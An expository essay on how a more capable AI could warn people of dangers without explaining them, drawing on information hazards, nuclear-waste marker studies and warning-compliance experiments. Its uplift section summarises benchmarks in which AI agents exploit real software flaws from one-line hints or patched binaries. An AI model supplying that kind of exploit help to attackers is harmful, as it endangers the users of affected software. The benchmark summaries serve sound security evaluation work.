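# How a more capable AI should warn humans of dangers it will not explain

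## What makes an unexplained warning hard to give and hard to believe

An unexplained warning is a statement that something is dangerous, or an instruction to avoid it, whose sender deliberately leaves out the reason. Governments and engineers gave such warnings long before AI existed. They matter for AI because a system that knows more than its users may find dangers nobody else has noticed, and fully explaining some of these dangers would also tell people how to cause them. In one such case, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods.

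Suppose that chemical plants everywhere clean their storage tanks the same way, and that an AI checking procedures for one company finds that the cleaning can release a lethal gas. The conditions are so rare that no plant has created them by accident, but anyone who knew them could create them deliberately. If the AI (the sender) explains the danger, plant managers (the receivers) can check its reasoning, but anyone who wants to poison people also learns how to release the gas. If the AI only warns the managers, they have to take its word.

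Plant managers must believe the warning and act on it by cleaning their tanks some other way, and nobody must be able to work out the secret from it. The details that would persuade a sceptical manager, such as the temperature or the residue in the tank, are the ones a poisoner lacks. Managers also need detail to act. A manager who hears only that tank cleaning can be dangerous does not know what to change. An instruction to keep one solvent away from one residue is easy to follow, but a poisoner could learn from it where to begin experimenting. The AI could hide the dangerous step by asking plants to give up the whole procedure, but that costs more, and the more the AI asks for, the more convincing the managers will need.

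### What a warning gives away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He then sorts the hazards by the form the information takes. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea creates an idea hazard, even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard exists when drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data raises the risk, even if they are already published.

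An AI that withholds the recipe avoids the data hazard but may still create the other two. An adversary looking for an effective way to do harm has countless options to consider, which Bostrom calls a "vast search task". A warning narrows that search. A poisoner who reads about the tanks can ignore water mains and ventilation shafts and study a single cleaning procedure.

An unexplained warning also reveals that there is something to find. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. One reason is that people who know an answer exists can treat a failed attempt as one option ruled out and keep looking, while those who don't know have to treat it as a sign that the search is hopeless, and most give up. Secrecy can make this worse, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an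 idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

AI safety researchers call the help that an attacker gains uplift. The word has a milder sense elsewhere: as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, research on human performance uses it for any measurable improvement that comes from access to AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the harmful kind as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

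U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

An uplift ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well as before. If they could not do the task at all before, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues take that as a sign that the case needs the closest scrutiny. The same ratio can also measure how much a piece of information helps an attacker, by comparing the attacker's performance before and after a hint.

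Bostrom catalogued such hazards without estimating their size, but there are some measurements from software security. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on finding and exploiting 40 real flaws in 25 software systems, for which the owners had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. With no hint, the agents each found between 0% and 12.5% of the flaws, and the rewards for the flaws they found totalled $9,700 across all eight. When the researchers added a one-line hint naming only the general class of weakness, for example that users could get past an access check by supplying someone else's identifier, the total rose to $18,705, about 1.9 times as much. When given the full report on each flaw, the agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws, though for that task they were also given the exact test their attack had to pass.

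These models date from early 2025, and stronger ones may gain less from a hint or do more with it. Zhang and colleagues also weaken the case for secrecy by pointing out that the standard list holds fewer than 1,000 classes of weakness, so an attacker with enough computing power could try them all. Withholding the class therefore only delays such an attacker, and the length of the delay depends on how much each run costs.

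Acting on a warning can reveal as much as its wording does. Software makers usually repair a flaw by releasing a new version, which anyone can compare with the old one. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents old and repaired versions of real programs in compiled form, without the source code or any description of the flaw. On a subset of 20 tasks, the strongest agent produced working attacks on five when it had both versions and on two when it had only the old one. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is clear. The chemical plants have the same problem, because if they all stop buying one solvent in the same month, anyone who sees their supplier's orders can identify it.

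### When to heed a warning

Senders with aims of their own raise further difficulties. Suppose for now that the AI is honest and merely fallible, and that it examines 10,000 suspected dangers of which 1% are real. It warns in 90% of the real cases and, by mistake, in 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 100 real dangers it flags 90. Of the 9,900 harmless practices it flags 495, and these are its false alarms. A manager who receives a warning is therefore looking at one of 585, of which 90 are true, and the chance of real danger is 90/585, or 15.4%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without the head count:

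P(danger given a warning) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

About 95% of this AI's verdicts are correct, but more than five in six of its warnings are false because harmless practices far outnumber dangerous ones. Even if the AI caught all 100 real dangers, the chance that a given warning is true would rise only to 16.8%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

| Share of harmless cases that draw a warning | True warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is true |
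|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90.1% |

Without an explanation, the managers cannot examine the particular case, so they have to judge the warning by how reliable the sender is in general.

An attacker can also work out how likely a warning is to point to a real danger. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, most warnings would lead an attacker to nothing, but at 0.1%, nine in ten would lead to something real. A lower false-alarm rate therefore gives people more reason to heed an AI's warnings, but it also makes those warnings more useful to attackers, however they are worded.

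Whether the managers should act is a separate matter from whether the warning is probably true. The usual rule is to act when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss it would bring, exceeds the cost of acting:

p × L > C

Suppose a gas release would cost a plant $50 million and a new cleaning method would cost $2 million. Before any warning, the chance of a release is 1%, so the expected loss is $0.5 million and the plant should keep its current procedure. After the warning, the chance is 15.4% and the expected loss is $7.7 million, so the plant should switch, even though the warning is probably false. If the new method cost $10 million, the plant should ignore this sender's warning but act on one from a sender with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would raise the expected loss to $23.8 million.

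Under this rule, secrecy can also make a warning too expensive to follow. If the AI hides the dangerous procedure in a list of ten equally expensive ones, the cost of complying rises to $20 million while the expected loss the plant can avoid stays at $7.7 million, so a reasonable manager would do nothing.

All this assumes that the new method removes the danger entirely and that the plant bears the whole loss. If most of the deaths would be among neighbours, the manager may set L far too low. A bigger assumption is that the receiver knows the figures of 1%, 90% and 5%. Receivers seldom do, especially for a new kind of sender.

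### Substitutes for an explanation

Receivers who cannot have the reason for a warning can look for other evidence of whether it is true. The most familiar kind is a track record, the count of a sender's earlier warnings that turned out true or false, from which people can estimate the rates in the table. A track record takes time to build, and obeying a warning can prevent anyone from checking it: if every plant changes its cleaning method, no tank releases gas and nobody learns whether the AI was right. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for the sender if its warning were false, as when the AI's developer pays for the new cleaning method. Such a payment is good evidence that the developer believes the warning, but weaker evidence that the warning is correct. A trusted reviewer is a third party who sees the withheld reason and tells others whether the warning is sound.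 Receivers then depend on the reviewer's competence, and one more party knows the secret. Proof would be best, since it requires no faith in the sender, but an ordinary proof reveals its reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, avoids this problem for some mathematical claims, but not for a claim about what happens inside a real tank.

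### The basics of public-key cryptography

Several of the best-known unexplained warnings concern public-key cryptography, the mathematics that lets two strangers communicate securely over an open network. Each has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) divides public-key methods into key establishment and digital signatures. Key establishment gives two computers a shared secret for encrypting their traffic. A digital signature lets a computer check who issued a message or a software update and whether anyone has altered it. Anyone who could calculate private keys from public ones could read the traffic and forge the signatures.

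The two older families of methods make that calculation hard in different ways. RSA relies on multiplication being easier to do than to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. In serious use, the numbers are many hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Computers do this quickly by repeated doubling, but recovering the number from the point appears to be very slow. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. Two popular curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use numbers of 256 binary digits, and P-384 uses numbers of 384.

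Ryan Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that much of public-key cryptography rests on problems that we have good reason to believe would take too much computation to solve. For many methods, mathematicians can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular problem efficiently. But they don't know how hard that problem is, so a clever enough discovery could weaken a method that engineers everywhere have installed correctly.

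A large quantum computer would break both families, because an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would let it solve both problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to withstand quantum ones. The main NIST standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) advises organisations to replace key establishment first, since adversaries can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they can. The change takes years, and the timetable NIST published in October 2026 sets federal milestones of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures, and disallows the older methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes'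 *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

The label "post-quantum" describes a design goal and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature method, although no production system was affected. NIST (2026) has since assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its own post-quantum standards.

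## Markers for buried nuclear waste

The United States buries waste from its nuclear weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in a salt bed about 650 metres below the New Mexico desert. The waste is mostly gloves, rags, tools and other workshop rubbish contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. It should do little harm if left undisturbed, but someone drilling for water or oil could open a path to the surface, and some of the material will stay dangerous for thousands of years. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore required permanent markers and set the period of concern at 10,000 years. The people who most need the warning may speak no language now in use, and the government that buried the waste may no longer exist.

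In 1991 Sandia National Laboratories, which was assessing the site for the Department of Energy, asked 13 outside experts to design the markers and estimate how well they would work. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) contains their designs and estimates. The experts could explain the danger as fully as they liked, so their choices show how much explanation they thought a warning needed.

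### From "something is here" to a full explanation

Sandia had already asked a different panel who might one day dig at WIPP. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the future societies that panel's four teams imagined. For the markers, Sandia chose 13 people from 92 nominees and put six in Team A and seven in Team B. They included anthropologists, astronomers, materials scientists, a linguist, an architect and an artist. The teams worked separately on the same questions for about two months before comparing results.

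Both built on a scheme that David Givens, an anthropologist on Team B, had published in 1982. Givens sorted messages into four levels:

- Level I: people made something here.
- Level II: people made something here and it is dangerous.
- Level III: what it is, and why, when, where, who and how.
- Level IV: detailed records, with tables, maps and diagrams.

An unexplained warning stops at Level II, but both teams planned to put all four levels at the site. Team A added a fifth, the complete official record, for archives elsewhere. Even in its shortest inscription, the Level II message, Team A named the cause as "poisonous radioactive waste" and warned against digging or drilling into it before AD 12,000.

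Team A's preferred design, Menacing Earthworks, surrounds an empty square with jagged banks of earth. The square is left empty because people tend to put what they treasure in the middle. Visitors walking in between the banks come to curved granite walls with Level II and Level III messages in seven languages and a blank space where a later generation can add its own. Stone rooms hold the Level IV text, and four of them lie inside the corner banks so that erosion will expose them at different times.

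Team A wanted the landscape to unsettle people before they read a word. It wrote lines such as "This place is not a place of honor" to tell the designers what feeling the shapes should produce. Those lines have become the best-known part of the study, and many people mistake them for a proposed inscription.

Team B distrusted this appeal to feeling and wanted a plainly functional site. It proposed a ring of granite monoliths surrounded by banks about nine metres high, with a granite building in the middle to attract and inform visitors. There would be 16 or 32 monoliths, because a power of two would help later investigators work out how many were missing. Both teams chose cheap materials so that nobody would have a reason to take the markers.

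Wordless warnings proved hard to get right. Team A showed people a symbol that an earlier task force had proposed for buried waste, and some thought its downward arrow was an invitation to dig. A member of Team B who saw a sketch with the three-bladed radiation symbol asked, "Why are they burying all those submarine propellers?" Jon Lomberg, the team's artist, recalled an experiment by the designer Henry Dreyfuss in which three-year-olds shouted "poison" when they saw a skull and crossbones on a bottle, but "pirates" when it wasn't on one. An explanation in several forms lets readers correct such mistakes, since someone who misreads the picture may still understand the text or the map.

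### Why the teams wanted to give reasons

Museums are full of guardian figures from burial sites, and Team A thought these warnings had failed because intruders knew the graves held valuables. A bare "Keep Out" also makes people suspect valuables, much as Bostrom argued that visible secrecy signals the value of a secret. The museum evidence is biased, though, because figures that kept intruders away are still buried and uncounted. Team A kept human faces in its design, but they show horror and nausea so that visitors will fear for their own bodies rather than suspect buried treasure.

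The team also rejected threats such as "Touch one stone and you will die", because someone would eventually touch a stone, come to no harm and ignore the other warnings. Even a large radiation symbol might backfire, because a visitor with a detector would find only normal background radiation at the surface.

Reasons make a warning more precise, so harmless experiences are less likely to discredit it. People could safely build houses or farm on top of WIPP, because only deep drilling or excavation is dangerous. A farmer told only that the place is deadly will probably stop believing the warning after ploughing a field there unharmed. Knowing that the waste is 650 metres down would prevent this.

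Team B applied the same thinking to the size of the marked area. The government had set aside 16 square miles, or about 41 square kilometres, but the waste lies under roughly half a square kilometre. If markers covered the whole reserve, someone who drilled at a random point inside it would have about one chance in 80 of striking the waste. Nearly everyone who ignored the warning would find nothing unusual, and Team B expected them to stop believing the other messages too. It therefore proposed to mark only the ground above the waste. Team A accepted a wider margin of at least a quarter of a mile, in case radioactive material spread through the salt. An AI that hides a dangerous procedure in a long list of harmless ones faces Team B's problem, since most people who defy the list will come to no harm.

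People who know the reason for a warning can also repair the damage. In its Level IV text, Team A asks readers who notice unusual sickness in the region to look for unsealed boreholes and failed seals, and to close them with the best technology they have. A reader who had only been frightened away would not know what to look for.

Team B also argued on moral grounds that people have a right to know what their actions may cause. It insisted that every message be true, partly for that reason and partly because readers who caught one falsehood might reject the rest.

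Trauth and colleagues suggest that readers will differ in how much they need to know, and that technically advanced societies may be more inquisitive. Maureen Kaplan, an archaeologist on Team A, wrote a short story about such readers. Two future drillers reach the site, look at the carved faces and carry on. "Those faces aren't scary," one says. They send a photograph of the inscriptions to their head office, which orders them to stop after someone there translates the text. By then the drill has already broken on a layer of granite that the builders put above the waste. The story shows what Kaplan thought would work on a sceptic with a job to finish.

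### Would the markers work?

The day after the teams presented their designs, decision analysts helped them express their beliefs as probabilities. Each team judged its own design. Every estimate gave the markers at least an 85% chance of lasting 500 years in recognisable form. For 10,000 years, the estimates ranged from 40% to 85%.

The experts then estimated how likely intruders were to interpret the message correctly if the markers had survived. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that the warning both lasts and gets through. These are Team B's figures for people drilling for water 10,000 years from now:

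| Technology compared with the early 1990s | Markers survive | Drillers understand surviving markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Similar | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Less advanced | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The experts' probabilities look more precise than they are. Team A's members answered individually, and their estimates of the chance that drillers with technology like ours would understand the markers ranged from 5% for the materials scientist Dieter Ast to 95% for the architect Michael Brill. Team B called the probabilities the least certain part of its work and asked readers to judge the design on its merits. The experts' comparisons between groups of intruders are more reliable. They generally expected archaeologists and other scientists to do better than drillers, because scholars have more sources to consult. Ast put the chance for archaeologists at 70%.

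Sandia had also asked how likely people were to obey a warning they understood. Neither team gave a figure. Team A argued that its job ended once the intruder understood the message, because the regulation covered only inadvertent intrusion. Team B expected a carefully designed warning to reduce the danger but could not guarantee that any message would stop someone who understood it. The regulators had assumed that people who knew about the waste would leave it alone.

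The study estimates whether people would understand a fully explained warning. It does not estimate whether they would heed that warning, or one given without reasons, which is what an AI's designers would most want to know. Experiments on curiosity are a better guide to whether people would heed an unexplained warning.

### The argument for no marker at all

Two of the four teams on the earlier panel advised Sandia to leave WIPP unmarked, because a monument would draw curious visitors to a place they would otherwise walk past. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. The argument is serious, and Team A's own plans strengthened it. The team wanted markers on the scale of the Egyptian pyramids, since nobody would bother to translate an ordinary plaque in a dead language. But a monument impressive enough to make people translate its message would also attract visitors. Frederick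 Newmeyer, the team's linguist, predicted that the site would become one of the architectural marvels of the modern world and that "there will be no keeping people away". The team thought that in a society with medieval technology a frightening monument might become a religious site or a meeting place, though it doubted that worshippers would dig hundreds of metres down.

Both teams nevertheless insisted on marking the site. Team B pointed out that oil, gas and potash companies already worked in the area and might drill into an unmarked site by accident. Team A added that WIPP could not be hidden. Future scientists would detect the buried metal and radioactive material, and the ground would sink by at least half a foot as the salt settled. Finding these signs without an explanation would give them a reason to dig. Team A also thought it wrong not to tell people about a danger beneath them,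 even a small one, and compared the markers to the health warnings on cigarette packets.

Whether a marker is better than silence depends on how many people would dig there anyway. Where companies are already drilling, a marker can prevent many accidents, which outweighs the risk of attracting a few extra sightseers. Two teams on the earlier panel expected the search for oil and minerals around WIPP to end within 300 to 500 years. After that, there would be fewer accidents to prevent, so the case for silence would be stronger. But the curious people who still came would include archaeologists, whom the experts trusted most to read the message.

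Woodruff Sullivan, an astronomer on Team A, suggested that the most effective marker might be a limited amount of sickness or death among the first intruders, which would teach everyone else to stay away. He wanted somebody to estimate the likely deaths over 10,000 years and weigh them against the cost of the monument. That calculation is reasonable for a danger that harms a few people slowly, but relying on the first casualties as a warning would be a terrible policy for a danger that could kill thousands the first time.

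### The atomic priesthood

In 1980, a decade before the Sandia study, the Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force to find ways of keeping future people out of nuclear waste. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the task force warned engineers against using precious metals and valuable stones, which later generations would steal, and wanted scientific records kept in several libraries.

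Thomas Sebeok was a semiotician, a scholar of signs and how people interpret them. In his published lecture *Pandora's Box* (1982), he recalled that the engineering company Bechtel hired him for the task force soon after Ronald Reagan became president. Bechtel also commissioned his 1984 report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, according to *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (Progressive Geographies, 2025).

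Sebeok wanted to separate the warning from the reason for it. The public would receive a legend that made people avoid the site, and an annual ritual would preserve the legend. In *Pandora's Box*, Sebeok entrusted the truth to an "atomic priesthood", a commission of physicists, specialists in radiation sickness, anthropologists, linguists and other scholars who would choose their own successors. The Atomic Priesthood Project, named after the idea, quotes Sebeok's description of the legend as a "false trail" that would steer outsiders away for reasons unconnected with radiation.

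The scheme has the advantage that a living group, unlike an inscription, can reword its message as the language changes, long before the old version becomes unreadable. People can also follow a legend without knowing any science. Most of the Sandia experts gave a society with simple technology a poor chance of understanding the markers after 10,000 years, but such a society could still observe a taboo. And someone who knows the truth remains available to answer new questions, such as whether a new kind of mine nearby would be safe.

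Newmeyer's contribution to the Sandia study gives some evidence that reverence protects places. Developers have left the cemeteries in Queens, New York, alone even though the land would be very valuable. In many old cities of Europe and Asia, the only buildings more than a century or two old are temples and churches. But reverence does not always protect a site, and conquerors have deliberately destroyed sacred places, as the Romans did in Jerusalem in AD 70.

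The first difficulty is that the priests could abuse their power. Nobody outside the priesthood could tell whether a prohibition still protected the public or merely suited the priests, who could extend the forbidden land or refuse ever to reopen it. The danger at WIPP shrinks with time, and Team A's draft inscription describes the waste after 10,000 years as no more hazardous than the ore its radioactive material came from. People who know this can decide for themselves when to lift the ban, instead of waiting for the priests to tell them, as people who know only the legend must.

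The message would also change over time. An annual ritual means 10,000 retellings, and listeners who don't know the legend's purpose cannot tell a harmless embellishment from the loss of the detail that matters. Symbols can reverse their meaning in far less than 10,000 years. Lomberg's example was the swastika, a positive religious symbol in India that became the Nazi emblem in the twentieth century. The priests could consult their own records, but only as long as the institution survived and stayed honest, and no outsider could check either condition. Sebeok himself doubted that the plan was feasible, and the task force seems to have left it out of its final report.

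The false trail is the worst part because it turns a withheld reason into a lie. Cancer from radiation can take many years to appear, so the first people to break the taboo might seem unharmed, and others would stop believing the legend just as those people were spreading contamination. If the priests then revealed the truth, they would first have to admit that they had deceived everyone. Team B's rule against false messages was meant to prevent this loss of trust. The rule also applies to an AI that might invent a harmless-sounding reason for avoiding a dangerous procedure. An open refusal to explain is harder to accept than a good cover story, but people cannot later discover that it was false.

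Many of the priesthood's benefits do not depend on secrecy. Newmeyer suggested a staffed visitors' centre and a solemn memorial to the destructive power of nuclear energy, which would make the site something like a shrine while telling the truth about it. Team A wanted to inform local people from the start, arguing that a marker nobody understands today has no chance of being understood in the far future. Both teams wanted archives away from the site and maps at each repository showing the others around the world, so that knowledge lost in one place could survive in another. Observers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, attended the teams' presentations in 1992. The agency later took up the subject itself, and its *Overview of Phase-I of the Initiative on the Preservation of Records* describes the early work of a programme on keeping records, knowledge and memory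 across generations.

WIPP has since opened. Team A expected that another panel would make the final decision on the site's markers, perhaps around 2030, and could look back at the 1992 designs to see which ideas had lasted.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The marker teams wanted to explain everything and feared that nobody would understand. An AI warning of a danger it will not explain has the opposite problem, because people might understand the explanation well enough to misuse it. Team A's Level IV text lists the plutonium and other radioactive elements in the waste and describes how a borehole could connect salty water beneath the waste with the water above it, which a saboteur might find useful. The teams could include these details because the regulation concerned only accidental intrusion, and because reaching the waste would still take a drilling rig and a hole 650 metres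 deep. A saboteur would need only the explanation to exploit some of the dangers an AI might find.

Full disclosure also let Team A hand over responsibility. The team wrote that if future people understood the risk and decided the scrap metal was worth it, the decision was theirs. The sender of an unexplained warning cannot hand over responsibility this way, because it has withheld the information the receivers would need to decide.

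On the other hand, an AI can hold a conversation. It can notice that people have misunderstood, suggest a safe alternative and withdraw the warning once the danger has passed. In this respect it is more like Sebeok's priests, or a present-day trusted reviewer, than a granite monument. But if people ask enough questions, the AI's answers may reveal the explanation it set out to withhold, a problem the marker teams never had to consider. If the managers of the chemical plants ask whether cleaning at a lower temperature would be safe, a truthful answer helps them, but a poisoner could also learn from it whether temperature matters.

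## Experiments on why people ignore or test warnings

People who receive a warning may ignore it, or may become curious and test whether it is true. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied both reactions for decades, using broken doors, copying machines, web browsers and pens that give electric shocks. Their studies did not involve keeping dangerous information secret, but some researchers varied the reason people were given, and others checked whether people who obeyed a warning had understood it. The results give some idea of how much an explanation contributes to obedience.

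Warnings help on average, but not reliably. In 1997 Cox and colleagues pooled 79 comparisons from 15 studies and found that warnings produced an average gain in compliance of 15.7%. In a third of the comparisons, the warning made no difference or people behaved less safely with it. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) gathered 243 effect sizes from 66 articles because earlier meta-analyses had left many questions open.

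### What obeying costs

A product recall resembles the warning about the chemical tanks because the manufacturer knows more than the owner, and the owner has usually had no trouble with the product. *Human Factors in Product Recall Planning* (Arndt, Ayres and colleagues, 2001) collects the results of many recalls, which vary widely. Owners returned or repaired 72% of the major appliances in one official review, but only 3% of some string trimmers that might have had faulty wiring. A heavily publicized coffee maker recall recovered 13% of the machines. Many owners who kept theirs said it was their only coffee maker.

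Those owners knew about the danger and had a reason to believe in it, but they had no easy way to comply. Arndt and colleagues consider how hard it is to comply one of the most important influences on whether people obey a warning. In one experiment they cite, Michael Wogalter and colleagues put up a sign warning that a door was broken and could injure people. Almost everybody used the door anyway, unless there was another one a few feet away. In other experiments, signs about eye injuries got more racquetball players to wear goggles only when goggles were right beside the court, and warnings on bottles of spray cleaner got more people to wear gloves only if the gloves came with the bottle.

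Describing a more severe injury in a warning makes people in a laboratory rate a product as riskier, but according to Arndt and colleagues it generally doesn't change what people do. Car owners who responded to recall notices were no more likely to think the defect serious than owners who ignored them. These findings fit poorly with the rule of acting when p × L exceeds C, under which doubling the loss should matter as much as halving the cost. Consumers seem to give the cost far more weight. A chemical company with lawyers and insurers may follow the rule more closely than an individual consumer, but an AI should not expect to make up for a missing explanation by describing a worse disaster. Arndt and colleagues also warn that exaggeration can make a notice less credible.

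Arndt and colleagues were consultants who designed recall notices, and some of their conclusions suit manufacturers. For example, they propose that a recall has achieved a crucial goal if owners understand that there is a risk, even if most of them keep the product. That standard would be far too lenient for a warning about a lethal gas. Their evidence on cost is still hard to dismiss, because it comes from several research groups and covers very different products.

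*Warning compliance* (McKenna, 1988), an undergraduate thesis that Wogalter supervised, describes a small experiment that also tested the influence of other people. Students doing a chemistry task read a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when it took more effort. Whether the effort was large or small, students were more likely to comply if they saw one other person comply, and less likely if they saw one fail to. If the manager of one respected plant switches to the new cleaning method, others may follow without hearing any more about why. The same influence would work against the AI if the first plant to receive the warning ignored it.

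People also obey when disobedience has an immediate consequence. Campaigns for seat belts and motorcycle helmets achieved little until governments required their use and enforced the law, and people tend to obey out-of-order signs because a broken machine is no use. This suggests that an AI could direct some unexplained warnings to regulators. An AI that cannot persuade a thousand plant managers might only have to persuade one regulator, who could see the evidence in private and order the change. The managers would then obey the regulator, so the AI's credibility with them would matter much less.

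### An empty reason at the copying machine

An AI that will not explain a danger could still give people a reason that contains no information. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this kind of reason on 120 people at a university copying machine in New York. As each person was about to pay for copies, an experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new because everyone at a copying machine has to make copies.

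The researchers called the favour small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Big | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to a small favour if it comes with anything that sounds like a reason, without attending to what the reason is. When the favour was big, people apparently started listening, and the empty reason no longer helped.

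The experiment's groups were small, and the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five more people saying yes. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between those two groups, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The researchers got a statistically significant result by combining the two groups that heard a reason and comparing them with the group that heard none. For the big favour, the advantage of a real reason did not reach the usual threshold for significance. An experimenter would need about 100 people in each group, four times as many as there were, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 24% and 42%. Another weakness is that a man who knew the hypothesis ran half of the sessions, while a woman who did not know it ran the rest. More people agreed to her requests than to his, though the pattern across the reasons did not differ significantly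 between them.

In a second experiment, the same researchers mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory. It had no letterhead and asked questions such as whether forests or playgrounds are more enjoyable. Some covering letters took what the researchers considered the normal form, a signed request or an unsigned demand. The rest were signed demands or unsigned requests. Among the physicians, 11 of 20 returned the questionnaire when the letter had the normal form and 6 of 19 when it did not. The people from the directory showed no such preference: 4 of 20 replied to the normal form and 7 of 19 to the other, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The physicians presumably received more such letters and had stronger habits about answering them.

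Such habits could help an AI's warning succeed when it asks for something trivial. A person told not to mix two cleaning products "because it isn't safe" will probably just keep them apart. But replacing a chemical plant's cleaning method for $2 million is a big favour, and a manager would notice that "because the current method is dangerous" merely repeats the warning. Relying on empty reasons is also uncomfortable, because they work when people aren't paying attention and so would work just as well for an AI that was mistaken or had bad intentions.

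### What false alarms do to belief

*Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, examines how false alarms make people believe warnings less. Web browsers have since provided far more evidence than any laboratory could. When someone opens a secure website, the browser encrypts the connection and checks the server's identity. If the encryption is too weak or the check fails, the browser stops and shows an SSL warning, named after the encryption method. The cause may be a real attack or just a badly configured server. Syrian internet users, for example, saw these warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly intercepted traffic to Facebook.

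In the spring and summer of 2013, the makers of Firefox and Chrome recorded how people reacted to more than 25 million malware, phishing and SSL warnings. Malware warnings are about sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings are about sites that imitate others to steal passwords. The table shows how often people clicked past each kind. The Firefox figure for SSL warnings comes from a test version of the browser.

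| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people were most likely to ignore SSL warnings, which are also the most likely to be false. That is what you would expect if users had learned from experience, but it isn't proof, because the three warnings also look different and describe different dangers. The gap between the browsers is harder to interpret because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site and stop warning about it, while Chrome warned on every visit. Somebody who left one suspicious site but visited another nine times would have ignored one warning out of two in Firefox, and nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, and the measurements excluded those cases.

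Chrome's figure for malware also varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. One likely explanation is that Chrome sometimes blocked whole pages on well-known websites because they carried an advertisement from a dangerous source, and longtime visitors trusted the site more than the warning. The plant managers are in the same position, because they have cleaned their tanks this way for years and nobody has died.

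False alarms can also make people trust other warnings less. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues noted that people often confuse SSL warnings with malware and phishing warnings, so false alarms from the former can reduce trust in the latter, which are more reliable. Partly for this reason, they used red backgrounds only for malware and phishing warnings. An AI system that uses the same wording for a slightly risky recipe and a lethal industrial process could cause the same confusion.

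As the designers of the nuclear waste markers feared, people without an explanation may also mistake a true warning for a false alarm. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 15.4% chance that the warning about the tanks is true, then sees ten other plants use the old method once each without an accident. If the manager knows that even a real danger would cause an accident only once in 1,000 cleanings, ten safe cleanings are almost no evidence against the warning, and the chance that it is true falls only to 15.3%. But a manager who doesn't know how the danger arises might guess that it would cause an accident once in five cleanings. The chance of ten safe cleanings, if the danger were real, would then be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that the warning is true would fall to 1.9%. Both managers reason correctly, but the second had to guess the accident rate because the warning came without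 an explanation.

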